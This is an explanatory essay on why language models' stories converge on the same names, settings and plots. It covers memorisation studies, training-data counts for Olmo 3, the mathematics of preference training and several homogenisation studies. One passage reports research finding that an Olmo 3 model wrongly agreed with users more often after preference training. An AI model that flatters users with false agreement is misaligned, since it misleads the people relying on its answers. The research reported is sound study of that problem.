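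OpenAI hasn't published a list of the books it used for GPT-4, so Chang and colleagues tested which books the model had memorized. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction, each containing one character's name and no other names, and had the model fill in the missing name. This is almost impossible without knowing the book. Always answering "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers tried the task and got every answer wrong.

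GPT-4 got 98% for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% for the first *Harry Potter*. Its averages for whole categories were much lower and very uneven:

| Category | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Romance | 2.9% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
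| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4 scored higher on books that appear more often on the web. The correlation between its score and the number of Google results for phrases from the book was 0.74 for works out of copyright and 0.37 for later works. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both, since a popular book gets copied, quoted and pirated more.

The test measures memorisation, so it is a poor guide to how much of each genre the model was trained on. A model might learn the conventions of romance from a thousand novels that each appeared once in the corpus, without being able to recall any heroine's name. It could then score low on romance even though its training text contained a lot of it. The low scores for Black authors and for fiction from outside the US and UK show that GPT-4 had memorised those particular books less well, but they don't establish how much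 similar writing was in its training text.

A handful of much-copied books might also influence the names a model gives characters in unrelated stories. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrong, it was nearly four times as likely to offer one typical of the books it had memorised best as one typical of the books it had memorised least.

### Adding novels to an encyclopaedia

To measure how novels in the training text affect a model, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT from scratch with the same settings. BERT is a small model that fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, instead of predicting the next word. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, which they collected to recreate BookCorpus. The second mixture is roughly what the original BERT learned from.

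They then hid words one at a time in passages they had kept out of the training text. On Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia-only model guessed the hidden word 65% of the time and the mixed model 63%. On novels, the figures were 54% and 66%. Replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels therefore lowered accuracy by two percentage points on Wikipedia articles and raised it by twelve on novels.

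Roland and So also express the gain on fiction as 1.03 bits per word. Bits measure surprise, and one bit less doubles the correct word's probability, so the mixed model typically gave that word about twice the probability that the Wikipedia-only model did. This is an average over all words, including ones like "the" that both models would predict easily.

Even on Wikipedia, the mixed model was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "eyes", "asks", "could" and "something". Names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among its worst words relative to the other model. This surprised Roland and So, because the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher had argued that fiction is most distinctive in its use of invented proper names, which seem to refer to particular people who don't exist. Roland and So suggest that novels instead taught the model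 to keep track of someone through a passage, which pronouns require. A simpler explanation is that novels are full of pronouns, so the mixed model had more practice with them. The mixed model was also better at "scorer", "eldest" and the signs for pounds and euros, which fit neither explanation and may reflect chance differences between two training runs.

The difference was much easier to see in what the models wrote. BERT can't write a sentence from left to right, so Roland and So repeatedly hid random words and let the model replace them, until it had written all of the text. They generated a sample of fifty sentences this way. The Wikipedia-only model produced statements about elections, government departments, nesting birds, chart positions and sports fixtures. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, such as "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people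 and killing the culprits." Another quarter described characters' actions or thoughts.

Novels supplied only a quarter of the mixed model's training words, but about three-quarters of the sentences it generated read like fiction. This looks like threefold amplification by the definition used earlier. Some of the difference may come from sentence length, because sentences in novels tend to be shorter. If Wikipedia's sentences were twice as long as the novels', the novels would have supplied 40% of the training sentences, and the factor would be less than two. The three-quarters estimate is based on fifty sentences at most, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. It also depends on how Roland and So classified the sentences.

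They also looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, and kept the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had several characters talking, thinking about each other or touching. Nearly all came from a turning point in the story, such as a fight, a clue or a sex scene, and nearly all involved at least one man and one woman. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, a man clenches his jaw and the heroine takes it as a sign that he wants to argue. Wikipedia rarely describes such gestures, so it makes sense that a model would have to learn about them from novels.

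The two models differed only in their training text, so the result is good evidence for the argument's third premise, that a model's leanings come from that text. It is uncertain how far this carries over to a modern chatbot, because these models are tiny and of an old type, had no post-training, and each learned from a tiny fraction as much text as Olmo 3. The comparison with Wikipedia also makes the effect of novels look especially large, because an encyclopaedia has almost no dialogue. Adding the same novels to a web corpus that already contained forums and fan fiction would probably change the model's writing much less.

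### What people ask chatbots to write

Chatbot conversations are now also used as training text, especially for post-training. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, terms in effect from 25 September 2025 allow Anthropic to train models on people's chats unless they turn off a setting that they previously had to turn on. Companies rarely share these logs with outsiders, so the best evidence about their contents comes from WildChat, one of the four sets of good examples in Olmo 3's quality filter.

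The Allen Institute for AI collected the first WildChat dataset between April 2023 and May 2024. It offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the website Hugging Face to anyone who agreed to let their conversations be published. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations and found that 34% included a request for fiction, counting role-play and imaginary scenarios as well as stories. They labelled 300 conversations by hand to check the model. Of the conversations it classified as fiction, 97% were fiction, and it identified 94% of all the fiction in the sample. About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and just over a quarter was sexually explicit.

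Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Based on the study's estimates of user numbers, that is between about 90 and 200 people, who produced more than a quarter of all the English conversations in the dataset. When the study counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction dropped from 34% to 7.1%.

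Among the ten most prolific users, about 85% of requests for fiction were near-copies of earlier ones. The most prolific user started nearly the same story thousands of times. It is set in the world of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, and in most versions a character called Natsuki unexpectedly goes into labour at school. Another user, with more than 900 conversations, kept returning to a news editor named Meredith Lexington, who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. The actor Matthew Broderick appears in more than 200 of this user's conversations.

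WildChat isn't a representative sample of how people use chatbots. Its users found it on a site for machine-learning developers, and some may have come because it was free, needed no account or was available in countries where ChatGPT isn't offered. Others may have wanted to see how explicit the models would get. Gupta and colleagues think other services probably have similar heavy users. If so, any developer who trains on conversations without limiting how many come from each person will give a few enthusiasts a lot of influence over what its models learn about stories.

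A model trained on ChatGPT's replies in these conversations would learn a mixture of the users' taste and ChatGPT's. The users usually chose the characters, the relationships and the main events, often in detail, and their median opening request for fiction was 103 words long. ChatGPT supplied most of the prose and dialogue. In one story, for example, the user chose the time-travel plot and asked only for "some dialogues" when Meredith meets her mother as a teenager. ChatGPT added that her heart skips a beat and her voice quivers.

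Gupta and colleagues object to studies that give models a one-line request and then mark the story down for being predictable. Many of these users wanted something predictable, and romance and erotica depend on predictability. The objection is fair when judging quality, but a short request is still the better test of a model's own leanings, because someone who writes a 103-word request has already made many of the choices that would otherwise be left to the model.

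Some sample answers contain fiction that the prompt didn't ask for. In Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, the answer to "How can I ignite passion for reading in my child?" is a story about a boy called Alex. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found many examples like this and showed that the finished model had learned the pattern, responding to a set of simple questions in a literary style about 8% of the time.

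Ettinger and colleagues reused Tülu 3's sample answers in the extra training that Olmo 3 received before post-training. These answers made up about 1.1% of the text in that stage, more than 25 times Wikipedia's share of the main corpus. If researchers looking for the source of a habit count lighthouse words only in a model's post-training data, they could miss sample answers that the base model had already seen.

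## How a small set of examples can dominate a model's stories

Sample answers are a tiny part of a model's training text, but they may be the source of recurring story elements such as lighthouse keepers. Hamilton and Mimno counted recurring words in 20,000 stories by four models, then looked for the same words in the training text of Olmo 3, the only one of the four whose data is public. The words are rare in novels and on the web. Some are more common in Olmo 3's post-training data, but still far rarer there than in the stories it writes. So either training amplifies what is in the data, or the model draws on only a small part of the data when asked for a story.

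### Eleven words

The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Each model answered each of five requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models so they could afford to generate more stories, and they observed that larger models from the same families write much like the small ones.

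Another language model listed the character names, settings and professions in every story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models used, then picked out the most common ones with a statistical method that finds sharp drops in frequency. This left 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

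Words chosen because they are common in one collection will usually be rarer in any other, so a modest gap would mean little. The gap for lighthouses is much larger, since only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts mention one, although those stories are about as long as the models'. The gap for the professions is smaller, with "mayor" and "baker" seven or eight times as common in the models' stories as in published novels.

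All four models write about lighthouses, but they tend to give their characters different names. Gemini uses "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words, compared with nine for Claude. GPT-5.4 Mini tends to use "Mara", and Olmo 3 "Elara". Names also recur when the request is less open. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave their models five pictures or words to work into each story, and on average a model still gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

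Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models were probably trained on preference data containing these words. For three of the four models this is a guess, because their developers don't publish the data. An explanation based on a shared dataset would also have to account for why Claude's stories include the lighthouse but not Elias.

### The search through the training text

Hamilton and Mimno first checked 2,700 contemporary English books published between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. They then turned to Olmo 3's pre-training corpus, where about 33 million of 3.89 billion documents carry the label "Literature", and trained a classifier to separate fiction from everything else. Finally, they used the same classifier to find stories in the post-training data. These are some of their counts, in occurrences per million words:

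| Word | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo 3's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

In a test with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, a quarter of what the classifier labelled fiction was actually non-fiction. The true rates in fiction are therefore probably somewhat higher, but an error of that size can't account for a hundredfold difference.

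The post-training data looks like a plausible source for the names. "Elara" is 90 times as common there as in web fiction, and it hardly appears in novels. Other models wrote most of the stories in this data. Two models wrote Olmo 3's sample answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat requests, as Ettinger and colleagues describe, and QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered requests with precise instructions. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Elara is also the favourite name of Qwen 3.6 35B, a later Alibaba model, so Olmo 3 may well have picked up the name from another model's stories.

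The lighthouse is the most typical feature of Olmo 3's stories, but the word counts explain it least. In the post-training stories, "lighthouse" is only about twice as common as in web fiction, and "keeper" is rarer. Yet Olmo 3 uses "lighthouse" 194 times as often as the word appears in those stories, compared with 61 times for "Elara" and 17 times for "Elias".

Counted by story, 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain at least one of the 11 words. (The figures for the separate stages add up to 3,010.) The share rises with each stage:

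| Stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The last figure is misleading, though the figures together seem to point to the later stages. Hamilton and Mimno also break the stories down by dataset, and two datasets seem to supply nearly all the reinforcement-learning stories. In one, which consists of requests with several constraints to satisfy, 20.4% of the stories contain one of the words. In the other, a general mix, only 1.9% do, which is less than in SFT.

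Reinforcement learning also gives the model no story to copy, so any lighthouse in that data must be in a request or in a reference answer that a judge compares with the model's. For requests with constraints, Ettinger and colleagues used a program that checks only whether the answer meets the constraints, so it doesn't reward lighthouses.

Hamilton and Mimno, who ran the lighthouse study, conclude that how often the words appear in the training data can't explain how common they are in the model's stories. Nobody has removed the 3,053 source stories and retrained the model to see whether the lighthouses go away. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the study as tracing the pattern from end to end, to those 3,053 documents.

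### How a small advantage becomes a large one

Preference training can, in principle, make a rare kind of answer the usual one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard goal, which is to find the answer probabilities π that maximise

$$\text{average of } r(y) \;-\; \beta \times \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

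Here y is an answer and r(y) is its reward. π_ref(y) is the answer's probability before this stage, usually according to the SFT model. Both averages run over the answers that the trained model writes. The second one grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that counts. The best possible probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

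where Z is whatever number makes them sum to 1. Substituting this back turns the goal into

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \times \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is fixed. The average in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other set of probabilities does as well. DPO has the same target.

Suppose a model sets 4% of its stories in a lighthouse, and those stories earn 0.4 more reward than all the others, which are equally good. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a lighthouse by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The odds were 4 to 96. They become about 218 to 96, which is a probability of 69%. The result depends heavily on β:

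| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of lighthouse stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99% |

A reward advantage of 0.4 is small, since it means a rater comparing a lighthouse story with another story would pick the lighthouse story only 60% of the time. A β of 0.1 is also realistic, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives that value for the final training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between training setups, so the 69% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

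The same arithmetic shows how a feature can be uncommon in the preferred answers and still end up in most of a model's stories. Imagine 10,000 pairs of stories in which 8% of the preferred stories and 5.5% of the rejected ones have a lighthouse, independently of each other. In about 756 pairs only the preferred story has one, and in about 506 only the rejected story does. The other pairs give no evidence either way. When only one story has a lighthouse, it is the preferred story 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.4. If a model had lighthouses in 4% of its stories before training, training it to the formula's optimum on these pairs would raise that to 69%.

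Preference data therefore affects a model through the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If Olmo 3's rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have trained the model to write about them more. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses even slightly less often, the effect could be large. The rejected stories are also public, so this would be easy to check.

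The way the developers made the pairs gives some reason to expect a difference. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write each preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, write each rejected answer. Nobody rated the individual pairs, so anything the large model does more often than the small one counts as better, whether or not it is related to quality.

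At least one other habit seems to have spread this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrongly agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model produced more wrong agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on stories.

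Real training also stops well short of the formula's optimum. Ettinger and colleagues went through the preference data only once and found that stopping early was important for good results. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes a model and how far it could go.

### Whether the penalty protects variety

Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty for drift keeps a model's answers varied and prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue almost the opposite. They say training usually reaches its target, but with common settings that target is narrow. A small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. When two answers have the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, so a good answer that started out rare stays rare,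 however weak the penalty.

The two positions are closer than they sound. In the table above, the penalty preserves most of the variety only when it is strong. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising average reward creates the push towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes that push.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, as other developers have done, and reported that training remained stable. In open-ended chat, a model judge, again Qwen3 32B, gave the reward as a score between 0 and 1. Qwen's taste could thus enter twice, first through the answers it wrote for DPO and then through its scores. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version lost almost no variety, on balance, in the training after SFT, although training without a penalty could in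 theory lead a model to write the same story every time.

### Why a taste for the familiar is not enough

One way for an answer to earn extra reward is to appeal to raters' liking for familiar text, which Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*. They connect it to older findings in psychology that people come to like what they have seen before, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. They model the reward as the answer's real merit plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Put into the formula, the second part becomes

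$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Multiplying this by the original π_ref(y) gives the exponent γ = 1 + α/β in the sharpening formula.

The bias is modest in each comparison. Among the answers that raters had judged equally correct, being one standard deviation more typical raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. The formula raises that factor to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, 1.42 becomes about 33. (The measured α can't go straight into the exponent γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses that of the whole answer.)

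The bias also appears with other raters. In four other tests, including one on preference data rated by GPT-4, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62% of pairs. Some of this effect will be because better answers are also more fluent, since these tests didn't match the answers for correctness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias.

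As the earlier example of sea stories showed, sharpening makes an answer that is already the most common even more common, but it can't make a rarer answer the most common one.

French names look like a case of sharpening. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Leo is the most popular name both in the French birth register, where it accounts for 0.7% of births, and in stories that models write in French, where it accounts for 16.6% of characters. In English, none of the models' most frequent names is among the 100 most common in the American register. Those records stop in 2008, so they miss recent fashions, but Elara and Elias were clearly not the most common names in the population. Something other than typicality must explain why models use them so often.

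However, sharpening works on whole stories, not on settings. For example, a base model might have 800 different village stories, each with a probability of 0.01%, and 40 nearly interchangeable lighthouse stories, each with a probability of 0.1%. Villages are twice as common overall, but each lighthouse story is ten times as likely as each village story, so a γ of 2 makes lighthouses five times as common as villages. A rare subject can therefore become dominant through typicality alone if people always write about it in the same way. Lighthouse stories, with their lonely keepers and storms, might be that uniform, but nobody has measured whether they are.

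Another problem with typicality bias as an explanation is that Olmo 3's DPO pairs involved no raters, so raters' fondness for familiar text can't have entered there directly. It could have entered indirectly, through the training of the models that wrote the answers or through the model judge used in reinforcement learning.

A model that keeps giving the same few answers may still know the others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, models that kept picking the same option could still state how often each option should come up. The paper attributes the failure to post-training rather than to gaps in what the models know. Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, a prompting method called verbalized sampling, relies on this retained knowledge.

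### Explanations that remain untested

Much of the fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it contains adult content or crude humour. Olmo 3 doesn't normally write such things when asked for a story. Hamilton and Mimno guess that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, which leaves a lighthouse keeper called Elias among the safest choices.

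Developers sometimes reduce the amount of fan fiction in their training data. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared chat requests for reinforcement learning, they found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, a character from *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, in about 58,000 samples. Three other characters from the same game appeared more than 950 times each. To balance the data, they limited every character to at most ten appearances.

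Avoidance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if the other three models used one of the 11 words in every story, Olmo 3 must have used one in at least 53% of its stories for the average to reach 88.3%. Avoiding unsafe stories would produce that share on its own only if it ruled out more than 96% of the post-training stories without those words and none of the ones with them. But the 76,000 stories without those words surely include more than a few thousand harmless ones. Avoidance could still have made lighthouses more common at first, and preference training could then have increased their share further.

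A simpler possibility is that Olmo 3 closely copies its sample answers, but only those to similar requests. Most fiction requests in chat logs name the characters and the plot, whereas the answers to a bare "write a story" may often feature lighthouses. If 2,000 of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data answered bare requests, and 60% of those and 1.3% of the rest contained one of the 11 words, the overall share would still be 3.0%. A model that imitated this data perfectly would use one of the words in 60% of its answers to a bare request.

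By the earlier definitions, that would be amplification relative to all the stories but reflection relative to the relevant ones. Two findings suggest this is what happens. Hamilton and Mimno report that the lighthouse stories are spread over many topics but are particularly concentrated in generic fiction, which is what a bare request tends to produce. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT, before preference training could have exaggerated anything. Counting the words separately for short and detailed requests would test this explanation conclusively, at least for Olmo 3. It would still leave the question of where DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got their lighthouses.

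Also, no one knows whether the base model already favours these stories. All four models in the study had been through post-training. The low rates in web text suggest that a base model wouldn't write much about lighthouses, but they don't show what it would write after the words "write a story". Since the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 are public, researchers could ask each for a few thousand stories and see at which stage lighthouses become common. The best starting point would be the version before the extra training that included Tülu 3's sample answers.

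### The goblins

OpenAI traced its models' goblins more directly than anyone has traced the lighthouses, because it could inspect its own reward signals. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward behind the "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers with goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same task. Comparing answers to the same task comes close to measuring the reward advantage in the formula, the number missing for lighthouses, but OpenAI didn't say how large the advantage was.

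The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy and playful, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The formula would produce this result if the model had learned a single bonus for goblins that applied everywhere, because a fixed bonus multiplies the probability of any rare word by about the same factor. Goblins would still be much more common in the Nerdy personality because they started at a higher rate there.

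The habit then got into the training text. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. According to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026), the company told its coding agent, Codex, never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

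Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that is weak evidence about the cause. The personality accounted for two-thirds of all mentions, so retiring it would have removed about that many even if the model hadn't changed. The goblins' return in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, is more informative because it shows that the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first encouraged it. It doesn't show whether the sample answers or the reward sustained the habit, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the faulty signal.

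Searching the pre-training corpus would hardly have helped find the cause of the goblins, and the same may be true of lighthouses. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison on Claude or Gemini, but they could on Olmo 3, whose judge is a public model with published instructions. They could have the judge score pairs of stories that differ only in whether the hero keeps a lighthouse or drives a bus.

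## How alike the resulting writing is

A model could avoid details that are easy to count, such as lighthouses and goblins, and still tell much the same story every time. *Homogenisation* means that texts become more like one another than comparable texts written without the model. It can happen within one model, when its answers to a request barely differ; between models, when chatbots from different companies give similar answers; or between people, when those who write with a chatbot's help sound more alike than those who write alone. These may have different causes. One developer's sample answers could explain why its own chatbot repeats itself, but not why a dozen companies' chatbots resemble each other.

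### Which of two stories is closer to a third

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with stories by people. It uses 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction, and two stories that people had posted for each prompt. Each of these stories had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two stories for each prompt were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer had much chance to read the other's first. Each model then wrote two stories per prompt. The models were four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three open models of about 30 billion parameters, and three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from successive stages of post-training.

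Rating the similarity of two stories on a scale of one to ten is hard, so Thennal D K and Hatzel asked instead whether story A or story B has a narrative closer to that of a reference story. All three stories come from the same prompt. If the reference is by GPT-5.2, for example, A might be GPT-5.2's other story and B might be Gemini's. A model's self-similarity is the share of such comparisons in which its own other story is judged closer to the reference.

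Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 of these triplets and agreed with each other on 86% of them. Because 100 triplets were too few to compare particular models, an automated method judged all 53,240. GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and an *embedding* model turned each breakdown into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The method chose the candidate whose arrow had the higher *cosine similarity* to the reference's. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time.

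Nearly all the frontier and mid-sized models had a self-similarity between 80 and 90%, though Kimi K2.5 was lower at 73.9%. For people it was 30.8%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a person's story always competes against a model's, while a model's story competes against another model's nine times out of ten. If a model's two stories were no more alike than stories by different models, its self-similarity would be about 54% (50% against other models and roughly 90% against people). A score of 80 to 90% therefore means that a model's stories resemble each other more than they resemble other models' stories. Stories by different models are also alike. When the reference was by a model, a human candidate won only 9.2 to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model.

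The 30.8% has an odd implication, which is that a model's story is usually closer to one person's story than another person's story is. This needn't mean that models write like people. Picture each story as a point, with people's stories x and y scattered independently around a centre μ at an average squared distance of σ². Then

$$\text{average of } |x-y|^2 \;=\; \text{average of } |x-\mu|^2 + \text{average of } |y-\mu|^2 \;=\; 2\sigma^2$$

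Measured by squared distance, a story at the exact centre of a set of human stories is on average half as far from each of them as two human stories are from each other. A bland story can therefore be the nearest neighbour of many human stories even if no person would write it.

Thennal D K and Hatzel think that this happens as models grow and go through more post-training. They also had GPT-5 judge directly whether a second person's story or a model's story was closer to the first person's, and kept only the verdicts it gave with full confidence. GPT-5 chose the second person's story in 6.8% of comparisons with frontier models, 21.6% with mid-sized models and 50% with the small Olmo 3 versions. The larger models' stories may be closer to the human ones because they stick to the prompt more, and the prompt is the one thing that all the human stories have in common.

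The annotators' own verdicts support the same conclusion, but on very few cases. When the reference and one candidate were by people, the annotators chose the model's candidate in eight of 11 triplets (72.7%). Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 11% of the time. The evidence is firmer for references by a model, where the annotators preferred a different model's story to a person's in 91.1% of judgements on 28 triplets.

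Thennal D K and Hatzel tried two remedies, and neither helped much. First, they had the models write in turn, giving each one all the earlier models' stories for the prompt and instructing it to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories stayed much closer to each other than to people's. They then varied the sampling settings for the Olmo 3 versions. Top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely words, had no consistent effect. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had a clear effect only on the SFT version, whose self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%.

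These failures may be partly due to the test. Judging which of two stories is closer to a third gives only a ranking, so it can miss an increase in variety that leaves the ranking unchanged. Models given the same list of stories to avoid might also all switch to the same unusual kind of story.

### One model and many authors

Comparing one model with many authors may seem unfair, because the two human stories for a prompt come from different people, while a model's two stories come from the same model. A person who answered the same prompt twice would probably repeat things too. The most prolific user in the WildChat logs started nearly the same story thousands of times. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) calls this mismatch a "self-versus-cross asymmetry", in discussing research that compared one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between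 two different people.

Whether it is unfair to compare one model with many writers depends on the purpose. To find out whether a model is more repetitive than a single writer, researchers would need writers who answer the same prompt many times. But many authors are the right comparison for studying how a popular chatbot affects what people read. If a million people ask it for a bedtime story, the stories they would otherwise have told or read would have come from many authors.

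Another way around the problem is to let each model count as one author. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests:

- The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a hammer.
- Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind.
- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

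Wenger and Kenett chose these tests over stories so that shared habits of phrasing wouldn't count as shared ideas. For the statistical comparisons, they used only one model from each of seven developers. Individually, the models did as well as people or better. But the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, and telling the models to be more creative only slightly narrowed the gap. Some of the crowd workers may have used chatbots, but that would have made the human answers more alike, so the true gap could be larger.

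This answers the objection that any single model must have a limited range. But the seven models can't be treated as independent authors, because they may have learned from the same text or from one another.

### Second left at the bakery

In Franz Kafka's short story *Give It Up!*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue the story from the man's question 100 times. None of its endings resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 use a bakery as a landmark.

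To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story off at successive points and had a model write several new continuations from each. GPT-4 then checked which continuations contained something like a given piece of the original plot. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from cut j that echo plot segment i, the segment's score is

$$SG_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j}\,(-\log p_{i,j})}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j}}$$

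They call this the Sui Generis score, and a higher score means a more unusual plot segment. A segment that appears in half of the continuations from every cut scores 0.7, and one that appears in 1% of them scores 4.6. The constant λ is less than 1, so early cuts count for more. A twist that a model produces after reading only the first two sentences is more predictable than one it produces after reading almost the whole story.

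Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to score about 3,700 segments from 100 stories. Plot elements from the models' stories often recurred in new continuations, including those by the other model, while those from human stories rarely did. The scores agreed moderately with people's ratings of how surprising each segment was.

The result shows that models rarely come up with what people wrote, but because all the continuations came from models, it can't show that people's continuations vary more. If a hundred people finished Kafka's story, most of them might also have the policeman give directions, though they would probably choose the second left less often than the models did.

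### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied a wider range of writing, testing more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests adapted from real chats. They collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models gave the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

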